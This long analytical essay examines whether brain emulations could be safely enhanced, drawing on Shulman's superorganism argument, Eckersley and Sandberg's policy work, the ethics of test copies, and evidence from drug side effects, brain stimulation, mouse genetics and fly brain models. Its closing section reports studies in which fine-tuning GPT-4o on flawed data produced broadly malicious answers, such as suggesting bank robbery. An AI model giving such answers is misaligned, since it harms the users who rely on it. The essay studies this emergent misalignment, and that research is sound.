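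An emulation could be willing to be deleted for several reasons. Someone influenced by the philosopher Derek Parfit might think that psychological continuity is what matters, so being deleted and restarted from last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier prepared to die once for her country might be prepared to do it a hundred million times if other copies carried on her life. Even an emulation that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to encourage this willingness. If it were about to become two copies and cared equally about both, it would want each to care about the other as much as about itself.

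Competition then spreads the trait. Owners profit from making more emulations as long as each one earns more than its hardware costs to rent, so they keep making them until wages equal rent. Suppose each emulation then earns $100 a day and pays $100 in rent. If a new group can earn $110 on the same hardware, it can bid the rent above $100, and the others can no longer afford to run. A superorganism might gain a much larger advantage than 10% by restarting rested copies and deleting failed experiments.

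Shared aims would also help a group profit from its inventions. If an improved emulation copied itself without limit, it would soon drive down its own wages. A superorganism could limit its numbers without a court to enforce a patent or licence.

A government could ban such groups, but Shulman doubts that national bans would last. He considers an economy that doubles every few weeks. If two countries started with equal economies, and one doubled every four weeks and the other every eight, the first would be about 90 times as large as the second after a year. The slower country might abandon its rules, or the faster one might force it to.

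Willingness to accept deletion could also weaken deterrence. In Shulman's example, a power that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would see this as a 90% chance of death. Members of a superorganism might see it as little different from everyday deletion, because new copies could replace the dead once there was hardware to run them.

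He concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. A ruler could staff an army, a civil service and a police force with billions of copies of one trusted state, and even assign one to watch each resident. Replacing the copies regularly would prevent them from changing their minds. They could enforce a liberal constitution, a ban on weapons of mass destruction or a permanent tyranny. Making a singleton easier to create increases the danger of one with bad values but reduces the danger of endless competition.

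Two rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty on dangerous technology through joint inspection teams. Each side would supply copies that watched one another, and regularly restoring those copies to a saved state would stop them from carrying secrets home. This could provide the checks that two careful projects need, but competition might have changed the emulations before anyone set up such a system. Shulman therefore wants people to shape the first emulations well.

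His selection argument is strongest if hardware is scarce, anyone may make copies, and accepting deletion greatly raises output. Hanson thought contracts could secure much of the same cooperation without shared values, in which case superorganisms would spread more slowly. Restoring copies also doesn't protect against earlier corruption, because if an alteration has damaged the saved state, every copy restored from it will have the same damage.

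### Open development or strict control

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) look for policies that would make the technology safer. They think emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because processors would be slower and its effects more gradual. With less confidence, they suggest scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. This would increase the initial population of emulations, which might make it harder for copies of a single person to dominate.

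Their case for open development depends on computer security. If owners can protect their machines, an emulation has to rent or buy computing power, and nobody can build an army of copies on stolen hardware. Publishing the methods and software would then let many groups run emulations, so no group would gain a long secret lead. Outsiders could also find mistakes in the brain models.

If computers are easy to break into, publication could have the opposite effect. Anyone could run the published software on hacked computers, and the most skilled hackers would control the most workers. An emulation might also steal computing power to copy itself. Eckersley and Sandberg think such insecurity could destabilise relations between states. They see some reasons to expect that people can secure computers, and tentatively favour open science and free software. Early emulations would run poorly on hacked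 computers, so there may be time to improve security first.

Computer security would not stop people from misusing emulations on their own machines. If anyone could obtain and alter an emulation, the safety of the world might depend on the least careful owner. This is the main argument for a monopoly or strict regulation. A single authorised project could allow ten years per generation, stop after a modest gain and reject reckless volunteers without worrying that a rival would overtake it. But it could also make a disastrous mistake with no competitor to notice it, or use its emulations to seize power.

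The case for fewer projects is therefore stronger if a race among careless owners seems more dangerous than one owner's abuse of power. A middle course may be possible, because methods can be published without letting everyone alter minds. Governments could allow publication of safety tests and basic research while licensing large evolutionary searches and letting inspectors from several countries watch them. A search with a thousand fast copies would at first need enormous computing centres, which are hard to hide, but licensing would become harder to enforce as hardware improved.

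Another objection to publishing brain research is that work on emulation would also help people build brain-like AI, which would not begin with any person's values. Turchin replies that the success of artificial neural networks has already made such systems common, so further progress adds less danger than it once would have.

### The moral cost of testing

Thorough testing needs many copies, and some of them may suffer. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) begins with animals, because experimenters will probably emulate animal brains before human ones. His principle of analogy, as quoted by BioEdge, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and to treat it accordingly. For example, Gizmodo reports that he suggests giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

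The rule is much more demanding for human emulations. If a fifty-generation search produces 50,000 variants and each lives for one subjective year, the search involves 50,000 years of life, some of it spent in terror or confusion. By analogy, experimenters should treat each damaged variant as they would a person with brain damage, and could not simply delete it when a better candidate appeared.

Bradley and Saad explore the problem through a story about Emma, a composite emulation built by a company. The company gives her false chances to escape, copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her feel fear when she has unwanted thoughts and gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. One stage lasts about ten million subjective years but takes just under two calendar years. That is roughly the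 experience 5,000 copies could accumulate in that time at 1,000 times human speed. A later stage, with many copies, lasts ten billion subjective years.

They identify ten wrongs in this treatment: creation for bad reasons, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunted abilities and exclusion from politics. Several of these are also safety measures. The 3,000 staged temptations would work only if the emulation were deceived into believing they were real, and keeping a branch away from the outside world means confining it, so a project could make an emulation safer for others by treating it worse.

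Saving copies does not solve the problem of destruction. Storing a version of Emma instead of deleting her may avoid killing her, but Bradley and Saad object that making more versions to store multiplies the wrong of creating them. Someone would also have to protect the stored versions from later destruction. At one petabyte each, all 50,000 variants from the search would take up at least 50,000 petabytes, unless they could share most of their data.

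Consent seems a more promising answer, but Emma cannot agree to the process that first makes her capable of agreeing. She also cannot give informed consent while the company deceives her about her situation. Emulating a particular person would avoid part of this difficulty, since that person could study and agree to the plan before the scan. It is less clear whether this agreement would bind a copy that later wanted to stop, or a variant whose altered mind no longer resembled the original person's.

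The company might say that if it takes the time to treat Emma well, a less scrupulous rival will win. Bradley and Saad reply that companies help make this excuse true by acting on it, because each one that does so adds to the pressure on the others. Competition would thus weaken protections for emulations, just as it weakens protections against them.

The problem remains even if we doubt that emulations are conscious. Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to give at least a 50% probability that Emma is conscious and has moral interests. On current evidence, they think it is unreasonable to give less than a 1% probability that her interests matter as much as a human's. Even at 1%, ten billion subjective years of testing would have the same expected moral weight as 100 million years of human life.

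Experimenters could reduce the harm by using milder alterations, ending a trial at the first sign of distress and looking for ways to repair damaged variants. They could also test fewer variants, but they would then miss more of the rare faults. The treatment of test copies also affects safety, because an emulation that learned what had happened to thousands of its siblings might turn against the project even if its values had not drifted.

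## Evidence from living brains that were altered

Nobody has altered an emulated human brain, but doctors routinely alter living ones with drugs, electrodes and surgery, and geneticists alter the brains of mice. Their results help test whether a change made for one purpose can also affect what a mind wants, and whether the brain's parts depend on each other too closely to tolerate many changes.

### A drug for movement that alters motives

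Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger the brain needs to start and control movement. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate the same receptors as dopamine. These drugs ease stiffness and slowness, but they also affect the circuits that use dopamine to mark things as worth pursuing. Some patients develop impulse-control disorders, in which they gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

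NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* summarises the best-known survey, DOMINION, which a drug manufacturer supported. Researchers interviewed 3,090 randomly chosen patients at clinics in the United States and Canada. About 17% of those taking a dopamine agonist had at least one impulse control disorder, compared with about 7% of the others. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same gap among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%.

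A survey on a single day misses people whose problem has passed or has yet to begin. In *Data from: Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol, 2019), specialists interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Of the patients who began without an impulse control disorder, an estimated 51.5% of those who had ever taken a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never had. Higher doses and longer treatment each made the disorders more common, and the disorders gradually disappeared after patients stopped taking the drug.

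The frequency of impulse control disorders is uncertain. COPPADIS, a Spanish study reported in *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, found them in 12.7% of 613 patients and in 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. In ICARUS, another large study, the figure stayed between 26.5% and 29.3% over two years, according to *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease*. None of these studies assigned the drugs at random, and doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are more prone to the disorders anyway. But the effect of dose and the recovery after stopping are hard to explain unless the drug is at least partly responsible.

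All these patients had a brain disease before they took the drug. People with certain pituitary tumours also take dopamine agonists, to lower a hormone, and most of them do not have Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of such patients and found that agonists multiplied the odds of an impulse-control disorder by about 2.4. If 10% of untreated patients had a disorder, about 21% of treated patients would. Most of the studies were small, observed patients at only one point in time, and had a serious risk of bias, but they suggest that Parkinson's is not necessary for the drugs to have this effect.

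Bilbao and colleagues also pooled six studies that used the Barratt scale, a general impulsiveness questionnaire, and found no clear difference between treated and untreated people. The drug seems to strengthen particular desires in some patients without making them as a group noticeably more impulsive. A general personality test might therefore miss a similar change in an emulation unless the testers already knew which desire to ask about.

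A patient who gambles compulsively because of a drug may still think gambling is a waste of money. In that case the drug has changed the strength of a desire but not the patient's considered opinion of it, which is not quite the same as value drift. The difference may matter little for safety, because an emulation that sincerely disapproved of seizing power but could not resist doing so would still be dangerous.

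Stopping the drug can be a difficult remedy. In *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues followed 78 patients with a disorder for an average of 4.4 years, and 53.8% still had one at the end. This need not contradict Corvol's finding of recovery, because doctors considered withdrawing the agonist from only 19.2% of these patients. After changes to their treatment, 21.8% had more trouble starting movements. Patients may have to choose between moving freely and getting rid of the compulsion, and the owners of an enhanced emulation could similarly have to choose between keeping its new ability and restoring its old motives.

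Wirth and colleagues also found less cognitive decline among these patients than among 71 others who had taken agonists without developing a disorder (19.2% against 37.1%). This shows that intact reasoning is poor evidence of unchanged motives. It does not show that the disorders protect against cognitive decline, because the groups differed in other ways.

### Who notices the change

An altered mind may misjudge how it has changed, so doctors sometimes also ask patients' relatives. Staubo, Størset and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease*, gave the same questionnaires to 42 patients on agonists and to someone close to each patient. An earlier Swiss study of 64 pairs had found that patients reported fewer problems than their caregivers did. Staubo and colleagues found no such consistent difference, and on one questionnaire the patients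 reported slightly more problems.

Averages conceal large disagreements between individual patients and their caregivers. On the other questionnaire, the average total was under 9 points, but a patient's total could plausibly differ from the caregiver's by about 19 points in either direction. Three patients reported enough symptoms to suggest compulsive sexual behaviour, but none of their caregivers' answers reached the same threshold, so the caregivers were apparently unaware of the change. Staubo and colleagues speculate that people with severe problems may hide them out of shame or because they want to keep the drug.

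Staubo and colleagues say doctors took several years to recognize this side effect after the newer agonists were introduced. Few patients mentioned it unless someone asked. Engineers who altered an emulation could record everything it did, but they might also fail to ask about a side effect nobody expected.

### Deep brain stimulation

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver electrical pulses to part of the brain. For Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement and lies close to circuits for emotion and self-control. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off, so the treatment resembles changing one parameter of an emulation more than a drug does.

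Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evidence and found little sign that general traits such as extraversion or conscientiousness change. However, most of the studies it reviewed were small and relied on patients' own reports, and only one was a randomised trial.

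Pham and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, tested 40 patients before surgery and again after three months of stimulation. The patients rated themselves as less persistent than before, and relatives said they were more likely to act without thinking ahead. *Becoming more oneself?*, a study of people who received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, notes that Pham's patients rated themselves as unchanged in how likely they were to act without thinking ahead. They may have missed a change in themselves, although the relatives could also have been wrong.

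*Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* reports larger changes. Researchers asked 17 patients and their relatives to compare the patient's personality before and after stimulation. About 71% of the patients said they had become less extraverted, and 82% of the relatives saw more neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. But the median patient had begun treatment four years earlier. Memory is unreliable over such a period, and Parkinson's itself worsens and can make people anxious and withdrawn.

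*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* reports contrary evidence. Researchers asked 49 patients which characteristics they most feared losing, then had the patients and their care partners rate these characteristics over time. The ratings rose after surgery. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports no significant change in patients' values, which the researchers inferred from the patients' preferred activities. These activities are a rough guide to values, since a person can keep gardening and seeing friends while caring less about being honest with them.

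All these results are harder to interpret because patients often need less dopamine medication once stimulation begins. The lower dose may relieve an impulse-control disorder, but it can also leave patients apathetic. Comparing a patient before and after surgery therefore shows the combined effect of the electrodes, the lower dose and the advancing disease.

In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (2018), Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues reply to critics who thought ethicists had claimed too much from too little evidence. They accept that claims should match the evidence, but argue that even the trials the critics want may not reveal whether stimulation directly changes personality. An average can stay the same while some patients become reckless and others more cautious. Small trials can also miss rare effects. If stimulation seriously changed the character of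 one patient in fifty, a study of 40 patients would have a 45% chance of including no such patient. The evidence suggests that drastic changes are uncommon, but it cannot rule out a rate high enough to worry anyone about to enhance a very powerful mind.

### A tumour that changed a man's conduct

In 2000, a Virginia schoolteacher of about forty developed a sexual interest in children and made advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him, and shortly before his sentencing he went to hospital with a severe headache. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps people restrain their impulses. The urges disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour, and he eventually returned to his family. The urges came back the following year, and a scan showed the tumour had regrown. They disappeared again after a second operation.

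His doctors, Russell Swerdlow and Jeffrey Burns, described the case in the *Archives of Neurology*. It is unusually convincing for a case report because his conduct changed with the tumour's growth and removal twice. He knew throughout that what he was doing was wrong, so he had lost his restraint but kept his moral knowledge. An emulation with similar damage might do well on written questions about ethics and still lack restraint.

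The tumour may have released a desire that the man had previously suppressed, rather than created a new one. CBS News reported that he could not remember having such urges for most of his life, but he had an obvious reason to say so. CBS News also quoted a neurosurgeon, Patrick Kelly, who had never seen a tumour have this effect. The case shows only that brain damage can change someone's conduct this much. Many patients have tumours that do nothing similar, which suggests that such changes are rare.

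### Mice with better memories

The patients' doctors were trying to treat an illness, but geneticists have tried to make healthy animals learn better than usual, which is closer to enhancing an emulation.

The NMDA receptor helps to strengthen a synapse when signals reach it at nearly the same time. Receptors containing a component called NR2B stay open for longer, so signals can arrive further apart and still strengthen the connection. Young animals have more of these receptors than adults. In *Genetic enhancement of learning and memory in mice*, Tang and colleagues (1999) gave mice extra copies of the NR2B gene that were active in the forebrain. As adults, these mice remembered objects for longer than ordinary mice and learned faster to find a platform hidden under water. They formed stronger memories of places where they had received a shock, and learned sooner that such a place had become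 safe.

In *Genetic enhancement of inflammatory pain by forebrain NR2B overexpression*, Wei and colleagues (2001) tested how mice with the same kind of alteration responded to pain. The mice reacted normally to brief pain, but more strongly than ordinary mice to injections that caused lasting inflammation. Members of the original team replied that the animals might be learning more from pain rather than feeling more of it. On either view, an alteration that improved memory also changed how the animals responded to injury. This may explain why the alteration had not already evolved, although nobody has shown that it does.

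Other strains show how hard it is to predict the result. Migaud and colleagues (1998) altered PSD-95, a protein that anchors receptors at the synapse. The mice's synapses strengthened more readily than usual, which might have been expected to improve learning, but the mice were much worse at learning their way around. McGirr and colleagues (2016) reduced the activity of the enzyme PDE4B, and their mice did better on several tests of learning and memory. These mice were also less anxious and explored more, and a week after learning to fear a place, they showed less fear of it than ordinary mice did.

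A less anxious mouse may be happier, or it may be worse at avoiding predators. Either way, one alteration changed both its ability and its disposition, as one would expect from the theory of value drift. A mouse cannot say what it values, so researchers have to infer its motives from simple behaviour such as freezing or entering an open space. They could not detect a change in anything like a sense of fairness. They also study only the side effects they think to look for, and unsuccessful strains get less attention, so the published successes probably make enhancement look easier than it is.

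### Mice and marmosets with a larger cortex

Geneticists have also enlarged the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, which in humans handles much of perception, language and planning. ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans among living animals, makes certain cells in the developing brain divide more often before they turn into neurons. Heide and colleagues (2020) put the gene into marmosets (small monkeys), and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded neocortex. The researchers ended the experiment before birth, so nobody knows how the animals would have behaved.

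*Expression of human-specific ARHGAP11B in mice leads to neocortex expansion and increased memory flexibility* (Xing et al., 2021) reports that mice with the gene kept their larger neocortex as adults and adapted better when a task changed. Like the mice with less active PDE4B, they were also less anxious. Schmidt and colleagues (2021) gave mice a human gene called SRGAP2C, which increased the connections between areas of the cortex, and the mice became better at learning to tell sensations apart.

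These results are evidence that a mammalian brain can benefit from extra neurons or connections. But the extra cells were present while the brain was forming, so other areas could adapt their wiring to them, which might not happen in the emulation of an adult. The gains were also small, and were on simple tasks in mice, whose brains may have more room for improvement than a human's.

### Williams syndrome

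People with Williams syndrome are missing a stretch of about 25 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. Many are exceptionally friendly and, as children, approach strangers without the usual wariness. They often talk fluently and have large vocabularies, but have great difficulty with drawing, simple shape puzzles and arithmetic.

Terrence Deacon, whose account of the frontal cortex supports the argument that the brain's parts are closely tuned, explains the syndrome as a change in the balance between brain areas. The back of the cortex is smaller than normal in these patients, while the frontal areas are largely spared. Signals from the frontal areas, including those that draw attention to people and words, may therefore have more influence than usual. If he is right, an area can become dominant without growing.

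The syndrome is a poor test of this explanation because the missing genes have many effects. One makes elastin, a protein in blood vessel walls, and its loss causes heart problems. Another, GTF2I, may affect sociability more directly. Barak and colleagues (2019) removed the corresponding gene from the forebrain neurons of mice. The mice became unusually sociable and had less myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. A drug that promotes myelin brought their social behaviour closer to normal. This suggests that faulty insulation could explain some of the friendliness without any change in the relative size of brain areas.

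Williams syndrome shows that a physical change to the brain can strengthen one social motive while leaving the person's other motives recognisably human. Many people with the syndrome have severe anxieties about things other than strangers. Their friendliness might look like an improvement on a test of kindness, but it also makes them easy to exploit.

### Living with one hemisphere

Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by removing most or all of one half of the cerebrum (hemispherectomy) or by leaving it in place and cutting its connections to the rest of the brain (hemispherotomy). Patients usually lose part of their sight and fine control of the hand opposite the treated side. Many have learning difficulties, often because of the disease that made the operation necessary, but some go on to hold jobs and live independently.

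For *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere* (2019), Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere between the ages of three months and eleven years. They compared the remaining hemisphere with the same hemisphere in healthy people. It had the usual networks, which are groups of brain areas whose activity rises and falls together while a person rests. Activity within each network was about as well coordinated as in healthy people, but the connections between networks were stronger. The remaining hemisphere may have compensated by sharing work more widely, although the scans cannot show whether the extra connections helped.

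The six volunteers had done well enough to take part, and children's brains are better at reorganising than adults'. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who had lost the use of most of one hemisphere to a massive stroke as an adult. Six years later he was functioning well. Compared with 20 healthy people, he had stronger connections between all seven networks the researchers examined in his remaining hemisphere. An adult brain can therefore show a similar pattern after a very large loss, but many people who have strokes of this kind die or remain severely disabled.

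Normal-looking networks do not prove that brain tissue is doing useful work. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients whose disconnected hemisphere still had organised networks, although its blood flow was only 37% of the healthy average in one patient and 76% in the other. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) also reports one of the standard resting networks in disconnected hemispheres. Such a hemisphere no longer directs the person's speech or plans. Engineers comparing an altered emulation's activity with the original's would need more than a familiar pattern of networks to conclude that its mind was intact.

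### How much change a brain can take

The animal experiments do not fit the strongest version of the tuned-parts argument, in which almost any attempt to improve a brain would break it. Single changes have improved memory in otherwise healthy animals, and mice with a larger neocortex have still grown up and learned. Hemispherectomy gives some support to Hanson's view that brains have spare capacity, although patients still lose abilities.

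The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument much better. The parts of the brain are connected closely enough that a change aimed at one function often affects another. A drug for movement can cause gambling, and a receptor that improves memory can change the response to pain. These side effects are worrying for an emulation partly because they do not destroy the mind. Operators would easily notice a breakdown, but a capable mind with one stronger desire or one weaker fear could pass its tests and become the basis for the next version.

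Nobody knows how often this would happen with an emulation. In DOMINION, disorders were about ten percentage points more common among patients on agonists than among the rest. If each alteration to an emulation had a 10% chance of changing an important motive, twenty alterations would have only a 12% chance of changing none. The actual chance per alteration could be far lower, because dopamine agonists act directly on the reward system, which engineers could avoid. It could also be higher for changes large enough to produce superhuman ability.

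The evidence is weakest on repeated enhancement, which was Yudkowsky's main worry, because each of these experiments made one main change and then observed the result. Researchers could test repeated enhancement directly in mice by adding several alterations that each improve learning, one at a time and in different orders, and measuring fear, pain and social behaviour after every step. If the side effects grew faster than the gains, that would support Yudkowsky's worry, at least for mice.

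## Evidence from neural networks run as software

Experiments on living brains show what one change can do, but engineers could set any parameter in an emulation and repeat the experiment thousands of times. Some programs already allow this. A few copy the wiring of an animal's brain, though none of them has an ability anyone would want to enhance. Artificial neural networks, such as large language models, are far more capable but do not copy any brain.

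### A fruit fly's brain as a program

The nearest thing to an emulation is a model of a fruit fly's brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used the connectome of an adult fly to simulate 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, which means its running total of input decays between signals.

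Let v be a neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts, and let g be the input acting on it. With time in milliseconds, the model calculates

dv/dt = (g − v)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

When another neuron fires, g rises 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 for every synapse between the two, or falls by that amount if the sender inhibits other neurons. If v reaches 7, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds. Inputs that arrive together raise v by at most about 16% of the jump in g. A resting neuron therefore fires only if about 160 excitatory synapses act on it at once, or if fewer act several times in quick succession.

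Shiu and colleagues left only one value, 0.275, free to adjust and took the others from earlier research on flies. The model needed no training. Its neurons all stay silent until an experimenter activates some of them.

The first test concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, a tube-like mouthpart. The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, and activity spread to the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. This happened in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one out of 100 simulations after they randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

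They then stimulated each of the 200 neurons that responded most strongly to sugar, one at a time, to see whether it could drive the motor neuron by itself. They also silenced each one while the sugar signal was on, to see whether the motor neuron's response depended on it. In the model, 47 neurons could drive the response, and the response also depended on 14 of these.

To check such predictions, the researchers bred flies in which light switches chosen neurons on or off. In one comparison, they activated 106 types of neuron. The model had predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and ten did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them also made the fly extend it. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no effect" would have given 92 correct answers. Across all 164 testable predictions, 91% were correct, or 84%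 without this comparison.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that one group of taste neurons helps attract flies to mild salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though less strongly than bitter tastes do, and experiments on flies confirmed both predictions. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it, although the connections alone might suggest that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction.

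The model can also show where an alteration is likely to have side effects. At matched strengths, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common. Sugar and bitter tastes shared only two. Engineers who changed the neurons shared by sugar and water to make a fly keener on sugar would probably change its response to water too. Experiments on real flies showed a similar overlap, since silencing the sugar-sensing neurons made the flies less likely to extend the proboscis to water. A connectome could therefore help engineers decide which side effects to test for, help that doctors did not have when they first prescribed dopamine agonists.

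In the silencing experiments, removing one neuron generally had the greatest effect when the sugar signal was weak. When the signal was strong, other routes through the network made up for the loss. An altered emulation could similarly pass easy tests and fail only when the original would have relied on a faint signal, such as slight unease about a plan.

Most of the model's mistakes involved something it left out. Its neurons have no activity at rest, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to inhibit unless another signal is present. The model failed to predict the effect of some inhibitory neurons. It also wrongly predicted that one neuron was unimportant for feeding. Further experiments suggested that this neuron works by releasing neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model lacks. Shiu and colleagues also left out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and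 internal states such as hunger.

### A virtual body for the fly

In March 2026, the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected this brain model to a simulated body. Andregg (2026) announced the result on social media in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* and claimed "91% behavior accuracy". The number apparently comes from Shiu and colleagues, who reported that 91% of the predictions from a brain model without a body were correct. It doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

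Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was published two days later and was more cautious. It describes a body with 87 joints in a physics simulator and a brain model with about 140,000 neurons. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the body to the brain model, calculates the response and moves the body accordingly. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean simulated dust from its antennae, and then eats.

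Real flies have over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the rest of the body. Eon's program uses only a handful of them. Two types steer, another sets the forward speed, and a few others start actions such as grooming. Separate controllers then move the legs, and those for walking had already learned to do so by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each brain signal affects the body. The brain model also receives visual signals, but Eon calls them "decorative" because they have little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour. The company warns against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone can produce all of a fly's behaviour.

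Neuroscientists at the University of Washington answered the announcement with a deliberately absurd model. *The digital sphinx* joins the connectome of a worm, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to the simulated body of a fly. The researchers left the worm's network fixed and trained artificial networks to link it to the body, rewarding movements that matched a real fly's walk. The model walked convincingly, so a realistic walk is poor evidence that a brain model works like the animal's brain. The trained parts around the brain model may be producing the walk.

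The journal eLife published three reviews of the paper. The reviewers accept this warning but find faults in the experiment. One wanted the researchers to replace the worm's network with a random one, to show whether the worm's network contributed anything. Two pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. One of these two also asked how anyone would recognise a meaningless model if it contained a fly's brain and looked plausible from the start.

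One way to test whether a brain model's behaviour comes from its wiring is to shuffle the connections. The feeding model passes this test, since it had no training and stopped working when the researchers scrambled its connection strengths. The evidence for it is therefore much better than the evidence for the embodied fly's walk, which depends on trained controllers. An enhanced emulation would raise the same difficulty, because trained modules added around a damaged brain model might hide the damage by producing the expected behaviour.

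A newer map of a fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026, could replace some of Eon's hand-made links. The map, described in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, traces how the central nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. It suggests that local circuits share the control of behaviour with the brain. If so, a model of the brain alone leaves out part of what controls an animal's behaviour.

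### Larger simulations with guessed wiring

Nobody has mapped every synapse in a mouse or human brain, so researchers simulating larger brains have to fill in most of the wiring. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, describes a simulation of a mouse's cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions.

A team led from Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain contains. Their platform, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024), is based on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) of individual people. MRI can show the main bundles of nerve fibres, but each point in a scan covers thousands of neurons. The simulated connections between individual cells are therefore guesses, made within limits set by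 what biologists know. The researchers can then adjust the model until its overall activity resembles that in the scans.

The simulated brain has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, roughly half as many as in a human brain. It runs at about 1/120 the speed of a real brain, so simulating one day of brain activity would take about four months. Many enhancement plans assume a speed 1,000 times that of a human brain, and the simulation would have to run about 120,000 times faster to reach it.

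Lu and colleagues aim to reproduce the brain's activity at rest and some aspects of its activity during tasks. Under Zanichelli and colleagues' definitions, the program is therefore a simulation rather than an emulation. It matches some of the brain's outputs, but it cannot contain the person's memories, because the scan never recorded the synapses that store them. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* reports on a recent review that reached a similar conclusion, that the faithfulness of a brain model depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure and check, as well as on computing power.

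### Why no brain model can test enhancement yet

Learning is the most important thing missing from the fly model. Its synapses have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn to use added neurons or practise with an attached tool. Researchers also cannot use it to study whether a brain adapts to an alteration or drifts further after it. Eon Systems notes that hunger, arousal, hormones and mating state are largely missing too, although these help determine what a real fly wants at any moment. The model therefore has little that researchers could call a motive and monitor for changes.

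Even a better model would be hard to check once it was enhanced. Shiu and colleagues could check their predictions because they could switch the same neurons on or off in living flies. If engineers doubled the number of neurons in the model, no living fly would have the same brain. For small enhancements, researchers might breed a matching fly. They could use a gene that helps flies learn smells faster, make the corresponding change in the model, and see whether the model predicts the side effects seen in the flies.

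If the virtual fly could learn and get hungry, researchers could also test repeated enhancement on it, as they could in mice. After each change, they would check whether the fly still preferred sugar to bitter food and still fled from danger.

### Narrow training that changed conduct broadly

Large language models already have abilities worth improving, and developers routinely alter them. Each connection in these neural networks has a numerical strength, called a weight, that loosely corresponds to the strength of a synapse. Training sets the weights by having the network predict enormous amounts of text. Developers then change how the model behaves through fine-tuning, a shorter period of training on selected examples.

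In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o model on examples of computer code with security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad training. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious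 ones, so skimming the training material would not have been a reliable safeguard.

Broad misalignment appeared even when the network had no examples to copy. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, by scoring its answers and rewarding the wrong ones. The scores contained far less information than written examples would have. This method is closer than training on examples to how an evolutionary search would work on an emulation, since the search also supplies only a score and leaves open how the mind achieves it.

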